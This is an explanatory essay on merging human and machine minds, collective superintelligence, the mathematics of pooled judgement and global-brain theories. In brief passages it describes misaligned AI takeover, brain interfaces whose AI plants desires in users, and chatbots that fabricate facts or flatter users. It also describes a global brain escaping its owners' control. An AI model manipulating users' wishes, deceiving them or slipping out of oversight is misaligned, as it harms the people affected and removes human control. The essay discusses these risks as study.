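# Merging Human and Machine Minds into One: Collective Superintelligence and the Idea of a Global Mind

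## What it could mean for many minds to become one

A merger of minds is a hypothetical union of two or more minds, human or artificial, into something that thinks, acts or feels as one. The idea comes up in several largely unrelated fields. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect an intelligence far greater than a human's to take the form of a large system that people join through computer networks or brain implants. Neuroscientists have sent simple signals from one human brain to another. Some writers in transpersonal psychology, which studies experiences that seem to extend beyond the individual self, believe that every mind already belongs to a single greater mind.

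These people do not all mean the same thing by "one mind", and a made-up case helps to show the difference. Ruth and Idris are radiologists. Each has an implant that reads signals from the brain and sends signals back, and an AI system connects the two implants. Ruth notices a faint shadow on a scan. Before she says anything, Idris feels that he has seen the shadow before. The AI system finds the old scan he half remembers, compares it with the new one and sends them both the comparison. A minute later they have a diagnosis that neither would have reached alone, and neither can say who thought of it.

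Nobody has built this, but Lyreskog, Zohny and colleagues (2023) anticipate something close to it in *Merging Minds*, an interface between brains in which the computer acts as a "co-thinker" that organises what passes through and perhaps adds content of its own. They knew of no applications at the time, but thought the possibility was far from science fiction.

A colleague who watches Ruth and Idris at work might well remark that they are one mind. She could mean any of four things:

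- Ruth, Idris and the AI system process information together. They form a network.
- They pursue goals as a unit, with beliefs and plans that belong to the group. They form an agent.
- They share one stream of experience. Where there used to be two subjects (a subject is whoever or whatever has an experience), there is now one.
- They were never separate. Their minds were parts of one mind before any surgeon touched them. This is a metaphysical claim, a claim about what minds fundamentally are.

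### How the claims come apart

The network claim is the easiest to check, because it concerns what passes between the parts and what difference that makes. Matthews (2023), in *Hive and Distributed Mind*, offers some rough tests for telling a joint system from a collection of separate contributions. They ask whether the thinking fails when a part is removed, added or swapped, and whether the parts help or inhibit each other. The diagnosis depends on Idris's half-memory meeting her observation at the right moment. If it were just the average of their two opinions, another radiologist could replace him and little would change. The usual term for this is functional integration, the degree to which the parts of a system share information and act on it together.

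*In Defence of the Hivemind Society*, by the philosophers Danaher and Petersen, separates the question of whether a group is one agent from the question of whether it is one subject. A group has rational unity when its beliefs, desires, intentions and deliberation are coherent enough to make it a single rational agent. It has phenomenological unity when its members in some sense see, hear or feel the same thing. The paper plots the two on separate axes, since a group can have much of one and little of the other. The degree of each depends on how long the union lasts and how much the members share during it.

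The coffee market shows that a group can have one kind of unity without the others. When frost kills coffee plants in Brazil, the price of coffee goes up in Oslo, and thousands of people who never heard about the frost buy a little less. The market is unified as a network, which processes information that no single buyer or seller holds. But it is hard to name anything the market is trying to do, and harder to believe that it feels anything.

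A firm is different because it has aims. It adopts a strategy and keeps to it while staff come and go. Danaher and Petersen count companies as group agents, along with couples and teams. They argue that internal quarrels don't stop a group from being an agent, since a single human being also has conflicting desires. (They are more doubtful about whole states, where the discord is often too great.) Few people suppose that a firm has experiences of its own. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel has argued that if materialism is true, the United States is probably conscious, and someone persuaded by him might say the same of a large company. But his argument needs materialism and a good deal of further reasoning, because having goals is not enough to show that a group is conscious.

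Suppose that a device writes the same pain signal into two people's brains and carries nothing back. Both feel a burning in the left hand. One wants the experimenter to stop at once, while the other would rather continue for the fee. They have matching experiences but no common purpose or pooled information. Conjoined twins come close to this in real life. Danaher and Petersen note that shared limbs and bodily functions may give such twins some degree of shared experience, yet the famous nineteenth-century twins Chang and Eng Bunker seem to have had very different personalities.

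"The same pain" is ambiguous, however, because it can mean a single pain or two pains that match. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, imagines a twin who is a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself and has exactly the same conscious states. The twin is qualitatively identical to him, since all their qualities match, but not numerically identical, since there are two of them and killing one would leave the other alive. Likewise, the two people with the burning hand have two matching pains. The claim that Ruth and Idris have become one subject is much stronger, and evidence of a match, however close, does not establish it. Danaher and Petersen's phrase "in some sense" covers both readings.

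Agents are harder to separate from networks. In principle, a group can act as a unit without any communication among its members, as when two submarine crews with identical sealed orders carry out one plan for weeks. But the plan lasts only until something unexpected happens. A group agent that can change its mind needs its members to inform one another, so in practice any group that deserves to be called an agent will also be a network.

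The metaphysical claim, that there were never two minds to begin with, does not depend on the implants. If it is true of Ruth and Idris, it is equally true of two strangers on different continents, who still cannot read each other's thoughts or make decisions together. It therefore gives no support to the other three claims. Those claims don't support it either, because even the closest link an engineer could build would join two minds that had been separate.

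The claim about a single subject is much harder to test than the claims about networks and agents because it concerns phenomenal consciousness, experience as it feels from within. In the standard phrase, which Chalmers also uses, there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. There is something it is like for Ruth to see the shadow, and presumably nothing it is like for the scanner. Chalmers observes that someone could apparently know every physical fact about a mouse without knowing how life feels to it, or whether it feels like anything at all, and that no "consciousness meter" exists to settle the question. An engineer with full records from both implants could establish how much information Ruth and Idris exchange and how well their decisions cohere, but the records would not settle whether one subject or two looked at the scan. The engineer's answer would depend on which theory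 of consciousness they held.

The word "hivemind" is confusing because people mix these senses when they use it. In Edge's *Not Machines Plural, Machine Singular*, the writer opens a computer in the morning, connects to a hundred million other minds and machines, spends 45 minutes answering what has come in, and calls the whole a hive mind. This describes a network, but Danaher and Petersen require more. In their broad sense, a hivemind exists when individual agents together form a further agent of some moral significance. In their narrow sense, the members have dissolved into the collective, cannot be recovered as separate entities, and have no moral value of their own. They doubt there is a sharp line between the two senses. A happy marriage might qualify in the broad sense, while only something like the Borg, the villains of *Star Trek* who absorb whole species, would qualify in the narrow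 one. The word is most useful in the broad sense, for a group whose members are joined so closely that the group is itself an agent of some moral significance.

### Superintelligence, alone and in company

Superintelligence is an intellect that greatly outperforms the best human minds in nearly every domain. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the term, distinguished three forms:

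- Speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, only much faster, so that the outside world would seem very slow to it. This is the gloss in *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book.
- Collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, far exceeds that of any present cognitive system, to follow the wording of EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*.
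- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a typical human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent, according to EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence*.

A large firm helps illustrate the differences. The explainer *Are corporations superintelligent* says that a corporation can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because those jobs divide into human-sized pieces. It cannot write an operating system in one minute, however many programmers it hires, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

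Groups also lose some efficiency because their members have to communicate with each other. *Superintelligence 5* argues that a speed superintelligence of comparable power could therefore do anything a collective can at least as well. The differences between the three forms of superintelligence may matter less in the long run, though, since Bostrom thought that any of them could eventually build the others.

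Collective superintelligence is the form of superintelligence most relevant to mergers, and it is defined only by performance. A network that performed well enough would qualify even if it had no goals or consciousness of its own. So even a correct forecast of collective superintelligence would not imply that a shared self will emerge.

A collective superintelligence need not contain any people either. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that one artificial superintelligence may consist of millions of instances of an AI system running in parallel. It lists large collectives of AI agents as one of four pathways to superintelligence, along with scaling up, new paradigms, and AI that improves AI. Such a collective could be a mass of near-identical copies that constantly share what they learn, like the Borg. Because it is hard to say where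 an individual ends and a collective begins, the report defines superintelligence by a standard above both. The system must reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with the technology of 2010, and do the work perhaps ten times faster. By that standard, linking a few clever people, or even a few hundred, would not obviously produce a superintelligence.

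Much of the interest in merging comes from a worry about alignment, the problem of making an AI system's goals and conduct fit what people want or ought to want. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* includes AI takeover among its dangers, in which a sufficiently advanced system is misaligned with humanity and able to overpower it. The worry is usually about a machine separate from the people it might harm, but Ruth and Idris's AI system is not separate from them and can write to their brains. Lyreskog and colleagues raise the possibility of interfaces that induce new desires or intentions in a person, with no clear way to tell where they came from. An AI system that did this might fit its users' wishes perfectly because it had created those wishes.

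"Transcendent superintelligence" has no settled definition. Here it loosely means superintelligence that goes beyond human minds by absorbing them into a larger whole. The idea is older than the term. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways in which technology might produce superhuman intelligence. One was a computer that woke up by itself, and another was biological improvement of the human intellect. The other two were mergers: large computer networks might "wake up" together with their users, or the interfaces between computers and people might become so intimate that the users themselves counted as superhumanly intelligent. Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, said that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He liked the idea that people might take part in the transcendence, and he foresaw minds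 in which pieces of ego could be copied and merged, and a self-awareness that grew or shrank to suit the problem.

His phrase "wake up" shows how easily the senses are confused. Literally, waking happens to a subject, whereas superhuman intelligence is a matter of performance, and a network could have that intelligence without waking.

### Routes to a merged mind

Most of these proposals use some kind of brain-computer interface, a device that reads signals from a brain, writes signals to it, or does both. Typically a computer records brain activity, analyses it, and turns the result into commands for another device. A brain-to-brain interface connects a device that reads from one brain to a device that writes to another, so that signals pass between people without speech or gesture. Lyreskog and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment, BrainNet, in which two people helped a third play a game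 like Tetris on a screen the third could not see, by sending signals that carried a decision about whether to rotate a block. Lyreskog and colleagues acknowledge that such tools may so far only connect minds, without creating a collective mind in any robust sense.

People might reach a merger by three main routes. Computer networks could connect people and machines so tightly that the whole works as one information-processing system, the "global brain" that the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the philosopher Susan Schneider have written about. Implants could connect a person to an AI system so closely that it served as an exocortex, an artificial extension that works with the brain as the brain's own parts work together. Or brain-to-brain links could carry more and more information until they led to mind coalescence, in which two or more minds join to any degree, from sharing a few memories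 to having a single stream of thought.

Whole brain emulation, often called mind uploading, would affect all three. It aims to copy a brain into software. In the version that Chalmers suggests may become feasible first, technicians freeze a brain, work through it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections, and load the result into a computer model that simulates how the neurons behave. In a gradual version, tiny devices learn to imitate the neurons one at a time and then replace them. Software is far easier to copy, edit and connect than living tissue, so two emulated minds could presumably be joined without surgery. Some theorists hold that emulated minds would not be conscious because only biological systems can be, but Chalmers leans towards the view that the right organisation is enough, whatever the material.

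The American physician Larry Dossey makes the transpersonal claim that all individual minds have always belonged to a single consciousness, which he calls the One Mind. On this view, joining them requires no process or hardware.

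## Groups that think better than any member

Companies and scientific fields already do intellectual work that no member could do alone, so collective intelligence is more familiar than any other route to superintelligence. Bostrom thought a group could become more capable by adding members or by organising them better. He illustrated the first with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with today's communications and a million times today's population. If a Newton or an Einstein appears once in every ten billion people, MegaEarth would have 700,000 of them alive at once.

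A commenter in the discussion under *Superintelligence 5* doubted that the number of people matters so much. Europe had fewer than 200 million people in 1700 and still produced Newton, while today's much larger supply of trained composers has not produced a thousand Mozarts. The commenter blamed limited attention, since scientists can read only so many papers and most of what extra scientists discover goes unnoticed. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries, and one who worked on graphene said each new experiment had to be much harder than the last. Nobody in the discussion had data that could distinguish between the two explanations. Under either one, a million times as many people would make much less than a million times as much progress.

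Organisations also improve slowly. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom guesses that the vast effort people put into improving networks and organisations raises humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of percent a year. He doubts that even a radical reform could cause a sudden leap, because an organisation run by humans has to work on human timescales.

Loosely joined groups, like corporations that design smartphones or sell coffee, do best on problems that divide into parts, especially when members can check each part separately. They struggle when every part of a problem depends on the others and nobody can verify one step without the rest. Bostrom suspected that some art, strategy and scientific breakthroughs, and perhaps much of philosophy, involve problems of this kind.

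Bostrom suggested that a loose group might eventually become one unified intellect, and so a quality superintelligence, if its members became more and more integrated. He even wondered, in a passage that organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s* reproduces, whether the internet might become a "virtual skull" for such an intellect. His suggestion offers a reason to want a merger. Colleagues normally have to put an idea into words before anyone else can use it. If Ruth and Idris merged, they could combine a faint impression with a half-memory before either was clear enough to describe, which might help with problems that are hard to divide among people. Bostrom gave no estimate of how much integration a unified intellect would require, and in his sense it need not be a single subject.

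A collective superintelligence need not be wise. Bostrom imagines an organisation of very well coordinated workers who together can invent most technologies and run most businesses, yet neglect precautions against destroying themselves. The organisation would still count as a collective superintelligence if it performed well enough.

### The arithmetic of pooled judgements

Groups can also gain accuracy without dividing the work. The French mathematician Condorcet showed how in 1785, in what is now called the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose a group votes on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. Each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and voters make mistakes independently of one another. Then a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows.

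For an odd number of voters n, the chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k from (n + 1)/2 up to n. Here k is the number of voters who get the answer right, and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing them. With three voters who are each right 60% of the time, the sum is 0.432 + 0.216, or about 65%. With 101 such voters it is about 98%. Nobody in the group has become any cleverer. Individual mistakes fall on both sides of the vote, and the slight lean towards the truth is what remains.

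The theorem also implies that a group can do worse than its members. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority vote among 101 of them is right about 2% of the time.

It also depends heavily on voters' errors being independent. Real voters read the same newspapers and fall for the same trick questions, so their errors tend to coincide. One standard way to represent this is the beta-binomial model. For each question, it draws the chance θ that a voter answers correctly from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Each voter then independently has that chance of being right. If average accuracy is p and the correlation between any two voters is ρ, the parameters of the beta distribution are p(1 − ρ)/ρ and (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ. For 60% accuracy and a correlation of 0.1, they are 5.4 and 3.6.

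| Voters, each right 60% of the time | Majority right, independent voters | Majority right, correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% |
| 11 | 75% | 68% |
| 101 | 98% | 73% |
| Unlimited | approaches 100% | approaches 74% |

A correlation of 0.1 sounds harmless, but it wipes out most of the gain. On about 26% of questions θ falls below one half, which means that the typical voter is more likely to be wrong than right. More voters only make the wrong answer more certain on those questions. Measured by how much the vote share varies, 101 voters with this correlation are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, or about nine. Eleven independent voters do better than any number of correlated ones. (Other models of dependence would give somewhat different figures for the same correlation.)

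This is a problem for anyone who hopes to make people wiser by joining their minds. Suppose two radiologists, Ruth and Idris, read a scan separately and then compare notes. Each has a fair chance of catching what the other missed. But if an implant gives Idris her impression before he has looked properly, his agreement tells her very little. The link makes them more confident while removing part of the benefit of a second reading.

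Communication can also make each member more accurate. Someone who has noticed a decisive fact can point it out, and a good argument may persuade people who would otherwise have voted wrongly. But the improvement would have to be large to make up for the lost independence. In the beta-binomial model, with a correlation of 0.1, each of the 101 voters would need to be right about 82% of the time for the majority to match the 98% accuracy that a majority of independent voters reaches when each is right 60% of the time. A group can avoid some of this trade-off by having members commit to an answer before they talk.

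The theorem covers only votes on a fixed set of answers. Ruth and Idris aren't voting when they combine Ruth's observation with Idris's memory to reach a diagnosis that neither had in mind, and close communication may be what they need. So a merger could make a group better at developing an answer but worse at checking it.

AI systems face a more severe form of the same problem. Bostrom describes a "copy clan", a group of identical or nearly identical programs with a common goal, which would avoid the quarrels that slow human groups. Yet identical programs with the same evidence will tend to make the same mistake, so a hundred votes from them may be little more reliable than one. Using different models only partly solves this problem. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 language models and found that, on one set of questions,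 when two models both got an answer wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies had built them.

### What experiments on groups have found

Woolley and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, asked whether groups have anything like an IQ. They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and a single statistical factor accounted for a little over 40% of the variation in their scores. This factor, which the researchers called collective intelligence, was only weakly related to the average or highest intelligence of the members. Groups scored higher when their members were good at reading emotions from photographs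 of eyes and when members shared the talking more evenly.

Other psychologists soon disputed both parts of the finding. In *The Structure of Group Task Performance*, Credé and Howardson (2017) reanalysed earlier data and found little support for a general factor. In *Smart Groups of Smart People*, Bates and Gupta (2017) ran three studies with 312 people. Individual IQ explained about 80% of the differences in group intelligence, and taking turns had no detectable effect.

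In response, *Quantifying Collective Intelligence in Human Groups* (Riedl et al., 2021) pooled 22 studies of 1,356 groups. It again found a general factor, and how a group worked together predicted that factor better than its members' skill did. The larger sample strengthens the evidence somewhat, but Woolley was one of the researchers, so this was not an independent check. It seems safe to say that some groups are generally better than others, but it is still unsettled how much of the difference comes from the way they interact. Even if Woolley is right, the factor compares groups with one another, so a group could score well on it when its best member would have done better alone.

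In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) analyzed 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to see whether people working with AI did better than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. On average, the combination did slightly worse. In one task, spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI system 73%, and the two together 69%. In another, identifying birds from pictures, people scored 81%, the AI system 73%, and the two together 90%. The people identifying birds were better than the AI system to begin with and apparently knew when to overrule it. Combinations also tended to lose accuracy on decisions and did better on tasks that involved creating something.

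Those experiments are dated, because most of them tested systems far weaker than today's. A later field experiment supports the more hopeful half of the result. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2025) had 776 professionals at Procter & Gamble develop product ideas, alone or in pairs, with or without AI. One person with AI did about as well as two people without it. Pairs with AI were the most likely to produce an exceptional idea, although on average they scored little higher than individuals with AI. The experiment had no group in which AI worked alone, so it does not show whether the people added anything the AI lacked.

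Researchers have since run similar comparisons on groups entirely of AI agents, programs that can plan and carry out tasks with tools. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025), by Kim, Gu and colleagues, tested 180 configurations of single agents and teams. On financial analysis, which splits easily into parts, a team under a central coordinator did about 80% better than a single agent. On planning tasks in which each step depended on the one before, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than a single agent. These results are close to what Bostrom's account would predict for loosely joined groups.

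### AI as a society of agents

Some researchers now expect advanced AI to arrive as a group of agents. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) consider how artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do any task that humans routinely do, might emerge from agents that each fall short of it. They call the result patchwork AGI. In their example, one agent takes on a financial report and assigns parts of it to others. A second agent searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes code to analyse the trends. The first agent then combines the results. The group can produce the report although no agent has all the necessary skills.

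Tomašev and colleagues expect such groups to emerge, mainly for economic reasons. A frontier model is too expensive for most jobs, so businesses have an incentive to buy cheaper specialized agents and build software that sends each task to the right one. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find and hire one another. Such a group might become a single agent with its own aims, as a firm does, or remain more like a market. A better program for assigning work might also make the group more capable than any of its members without anyone noticing. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest watching for networks that routinely solve problems in many fields that none of their agents could solve alone.

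People could also belong to a patchwork. Tomašev and colleagues admit that including a human might make the claim of AGI trivial, since a person can supply whatever the machines lack. They would still count a system as patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired people only for narrow or physical jobs. Humans would then be specialist parts of a mind whose goals they don't choose, which would be a strange kind of merger.

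The case for a patchwork partly depends on individual agents remaining limited, and that premise has weakened. In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could not reliably finish software tasks that take a person three hours. In May 2026, the testing organisation METR estimated in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview could complete, half the time, tasks that take a person 16 hours or more. A single agent with search, a document reader and the ability to run code could write the whole financial report. Cost is still a reason to use a patchwork, since a capable generalist can be needlessly expensive for simple work.

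Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) propose a bolder version of the idea in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They think intelligence has always been social, so the usual picture of a single giant machine mind is almost certainly wrong. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy, and in that sense the system he served was more intelligent than he was. They expect the next leap to come from billions of people and AI agents working in shifting combinations that grow "like a city".

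Evans and colleagues find evidence for this inside single models. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 work through a problem in writing before they answer, and the researchers report that this writing often resembles an argument among several people with different views. When the researchers strengthened this conversational pattern, accuracy on hard problems improved. Other models developed more of this pattern during training that rewarded only correct answers.

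The finding suggests that disagreement is useful, which fits the lesson about independence. However, the imagined debaters all share one model's knowledge and blind spots, so the benefit probably comes more from checking and exploring than from pooling independent errors. The finding also weakens the contrast between a group and a single mind. If a model controlled by one company can contain a whole society of thought, it might look like a group from the inside and still act on the world as a unit.

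Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* reports on a November 2025 talk at Harvard in which the economist Glen Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. Corporations, democracies, religions and cultures can all do things that individuals cannot. He wants engineers to treat AI as an extension of these human relationships, because a system cut off from people lacks the feedback that would keep it stable and useful.

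Weyl stresses common knowledge, which is what everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. In "The Emperor's New Clothes", each person in the crowd can see that the emperor is naked, but nobody can act on it until a child laughs. Common knowledge is compatible with Condorcet's demand for independence, though the two may sound like opposites. The crowd can trust its conclusion because each person looked separately, and it can act because the child made the conclusion public. In a permanently merged crowd, people would not look separately first.

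The obvious objection to Weyl is that he uses the word "superintelligence" too broadly. *Are corporations superintelligent* calls corporations superintelligent "only in a limited sense", since none meets Bostrom's definition. Weyl might answer that Bostrom's threshold is arbitrary. Bostrom set it relative to the early twenty-first century and conceded that today's humanity might come close to superintelligence by the standards of the Pleistocene, the age of the early hunter-gatherers.

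Still, the broad usage hides an important difference in how quickly a group can think as a whole. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but the company as a whole can apply only the thinking it did months or years earlier, when it designed its procedures. A collective of fast AI agents could rethink the procedures before the thief reached the door.

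## The global brain: people and machines as one worldwide system

A global brain, in which people and machines worldwide work as one system, would be the largest possible collective intelligence, since nearly everybody would belong to it. The idea is older than the internet. Heylighen's *Conceptions of a Global Brain* sorts its history into three strands: organicism, the comparison of society to a living body; encyclopedism, the aim of creating a universal store of knowledge; and emergentism, the expectation of a higher level of consciousness.

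### Where the idea came from

Organicists, who see society as a kind of organism, compare roads to arteries and factories to digestive organs. The Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer based his sociology on such comparisons. He argued that societies, like animals, become more complex as they grow, that their parts come to depend on one another, and that the whole outlives the parts. But he thought the comparison failed for the mind. He found nothing in society that corresponded to a brain, since consciousness is concentrated in a small part of an animal but spread through all the members of a society.

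Organicism also has an awkward political history. The Roman consul Menenius Agrippa calmed plebeians in revolt by telling them that the hands should not rebel against the other organs, or the whole body would die. Heylighen concedes that organicists tend to ignore conflict and so favour whoever is already in charge.

Encyclopedists were mainly interested in society's memory. In 1935 the Belgian bibliographer Paul Otlet imagined a machine that would record everything as it happened and let anyone read about it on a screen from an armchair. Three years later the novelist H. G. Wells proposed a "World Brain", a permanent encyclopedia that a large staff would keep up to date and everybody could consult. He hoped that a common understanding would lead to world peace. Wikipedia comes close to the memory that Wells wanted, as Heylighen notes, but it is still far from an active brain.

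The best-known emergentist was Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French palaeontologist and Jesuit priest. He believed that consciousness increases with complexity, especially with the number of connections between parts. In his view, evolution had produced the human brain and was now producing the noosphere, a network of thought and communication around the whole planet. He expected the noosphere to become something like a single super-consciousness. The Vatican suppressed his views, and his major works were published only after his death in 1955.

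Teilhard called the end of this process the Omega Point, where minds would unite around a personal centre that he identified with God. In *The Phenomenon of Man*, he argued that individual people would become more distinct in this union, because "union differentiates". Cells in a body become nerve, muscle and bone, people in a society take up different roles, and people who love each other become more fully themselves. He thought it was a mistake to confuse being a person with being separate from others. He considered a union that made people interchangeable a failure, and he accused the totalitarian movements of his time of building ant-hills.

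Teilhard's comparison with cells supports only half of this. Union has made a nerve cell more specialised than an amoeba, but also unable to survive alone. Teilhard needs the sort of distinctness that friends have, who can disagree or leave. His claim is therefore more convincing as a description of a good union than as a prediction about what close connection does to people. Even if love makes people more themselves, it doesn't follow that faster communication will.

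The British physicist Peter Russell coined the phrase "global brain" in 1982 and hoped that meditation would help people worldwide work together more deeply. He and the complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress suggested that a new level of organisation might appear when the world's population approached ten billion, since a brain has about ten billion neurons. Heylighen replies that the accepted figure is closer to 100 billion. In any case, the numbers don't explain why ten billion people should start to behave like a brain.

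The computer scientist Valentin Turchin described a general pattern in evolution that he called the metasystem transition, in which existing systems become parts of a larger one with a new level of control. Single cells went through this transition when they formed animals. In 1977 he predicted that people would connect their nervous systems directly and form a global superbeing.

### An intelligence explosion with no single machine at its centre

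Heylighen worked with Turchin from 1990 and tried to explain how partly selfish people could come to form such a system. The main obstacle is the free rider, who benefits from other people's efforts and contributes nothing. Heylighen and the social scientist Donald Campbell proposed that people who communicate closely put pressure on one another to conform, which restrains free riders. Groups with more cooperative rules then outcompete the rest, and better communication lets cooperation spread to larger groups.

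This solution has a drawback, since pressure to conform makes people's mistakes less independent. Competition between groups also stops working once a single group covers the planet, because that group has no rivals.

The web offers a gentler solution. Knowledge doesn't run out when people share it, and someone who publishes a useful program may get a better reputation and free corrections in return. People can also coordinate without talking. When one Wikipedia editor leaves an article half finished, another can see the gap and fill it. Heylighen calls this stigmergy, coordination through traces people leave in a shared medium.

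Heylighen and his student Johan Bollen also designed algorithms that would let the web learn from its users. If many readers go from page A to page B and then to page C, the system strengthens that path and eventually links A directly to C, much as repeated use strengthens connections in a brain. Heylighen's *The Global Brain* describes a later, more general model in which people and devices pass problems, questions and opportunities along a network. A link grows stronger whenever someone benefits from what comes through it.

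An intelligence explosion is a rapid, technology-driven rise in intelligence to far beyond the human level. Heylighen (2013), in *Return to Eden*, argues that it will not take place inside one AI system. The new intelligence will be distributed across all people and artefacts that the internet connects. Within a few decades, he expects, this global brain will have practical versions of four attributes that believers ascribe to God:

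- Omniscience means knowing everything needed to solve our problems.
- Omnipresence means being available anywhere at any time.
- Omnipotence means being able to provide any product or service at negligible cost.
- Omnibenevolence means aiming at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

These definitions are more modest than the words suggest, but they are not equally plausible. Anyone with a phone and a signal already has something close to omnipresence. Omniscience is much harder, because some problems need knowledge that nobody has. The argument for omnipotence works better for software than for physical goods. The ability to share knowledge without loss helps explain why another copy of a program costs almost nothing, but not why another house would. Omnibenevolence needs a further argument, because a network that strengthens any link useful to somebody would also strengthen links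 between swindlers who profit from working together.

Heylighen expects problems as the global brain develops. He warns of failures that spread through a tightly connected world, of "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, and of people losing abilities through a passive way of life. He also fears a backlash against rapid change.

A widely distributed intelligence can still have an owner. Heylighen says that no person, organisation or machine controls the global brain. This is a fair description of a web of independently written pages, but it fits chatbots less well, because millions of people use them and a few companies own them. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel complains that large technology companies and some governments are trying to create a future that they control. He otherwise shares much of Heylighen's forecast. He expects early forms of artificial general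 intelligence to interact with people and simpler AI systems, and the resulting network to become superintelligent before any single program does.

Goertzel also imagines a closer kind of union, which he calls a mindplex: a mind partly made of other minds. Each member has its own goals, knowledge and picture of itself. But members can put thoughts directly into one another's minds, lend out copies of themselves, or adopt each other's goals for a while. They can even fuse and separate again. Two software minds might fuse to design a bridge and part when they had finished, each changed by the experience. Nothing on today's internet comes close to this. Goertzel compares the mind of a present-day society to that of a young child who has grown up without language, because he thinks societies don't talk to each other or reason deliberately. (Diplomats and members of parliament might disagree.)

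### Schneider's Global Brain Argument

Schneider (2024), in *From LLMs to the Global Brain*, presents the idea as an explicit argument that doesn't need minds to fuse. It has four premises:

1. AI continues to improve until one or more "hyperintelligent" systems exist.
2. At least one of these systems is a global brain. It has an integrated presence across the worldwide internet, adapts as a complex system does, and includes or cooperates with leading apps and search engines.
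3. People become two-way nodes in this system by "wiring in" to it, through brain implants, wearable computers or ordinary handheld devices.
4. If the first three premises are true, these people become part of a global brain.

It follows that wired-in people become part of a global brain. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

Hyperintelligent systems include superintelligent ones and what Schneider calls savant systems. A savant system can deal with many subjects and far exceeds people in some ways, but has serious weaknesses in others. A chatbot, for example, may write ten pages in seconds but make up some of the facts, flatter its user or behave erratically. Schneider counts such chatbots as savant systems, so she thinks the first premise is already true. That is hard to dispute, partly because her standard is so low, but the category is useful. She thinks a savant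 system could become superintelligent without having the ordinary human mix of abilities, and people waiting for a humanlike machine might not notice.

Schneider is unsure only about the second premise. She says companies connect their services because it is profitable. Google's email, documents, maps and search share data and work together, and someone whose colleagues edit everything in Google Docs can't easily refuse to use it. Customers often want more integration too, such as a phone that unlocks their car. Schneider thinks this could produce a complex adaptive system, like an economy or a flock of birds, in which many parts adjust to one another and the whole behaves in ways no one would expect from the rules its parts follow.

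She can't tell whether a global brain already exists, because governments may run secret networks and because overlapping services make it hard to say where one network ends and another begins. If there isn't one yet, she expects one within five to ten years, barring unforeseen circumstances.

A global brain could be "leashed in", meaning that an organisation controls it, or "autonomous", meaning that it makes decisions, forms goals and acts on them, perhaps in ways its owners can't understand or predict. A leashed system could become autonomous over time. Schneider worries that nobody may be able to control a system that emerges from many companies' products.

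It isn't clear what would make the second premise false. Schneider's working definition requires a global brain to be either autonomous or controlled by an organisation, but almost any large commercial system meets that condition. She also requires integration without saying how much, and she leaves measurement aside. Google's services may already qualify under a loose reading, while under a strict one researchers wouldn't know what to look for and could still be arguing in 2035 about whether her forecast had come true.

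### Does using a phone make someone part of the system?

Schneider defines a node as anything that supplies sensory input to the system or computes something for it. A camera that films a beach is a one-way node, or u-node, because it sends information and receives none. A two-way node, or d-node, both influences the system and responds to it. Schneider thinks social media users are already d-nodes, even without implants. When someone lingers over an angry post, the software records this and shows them another, which affects their mood and what they read next.

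But two people who play chess by post also influence each other at every move, and neither is part of the other. It is more natural to call them both parts of a game. Similarly, one could say that a person and a social media feed are both parts of some larger system. For Schneider's argument to work, that larger system must be the global brain, yet she defines a global brain as a hyperintelligent *artificial* system. Her definition also includes human users among the possible nodes, which makes the fourth premise easy to accept, but a critic who thinks that people merely use the system will object that she has put the conclusion into the definition.

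A better test is what happens when people leave. The feed carries on as before if one person deletes an account, but if everyone does, the software has nothing to learn from and nothing to show. Users together therefore do work that the system needs, though any one of them is replaceable. Someone whose reactions constantly adjust a feed is part of a larger system in roughly the way that a voter is part of an electorate, while someone who checks a train time once a week is only a user. Even for the first person, being part of the system is far from a merger of minds.

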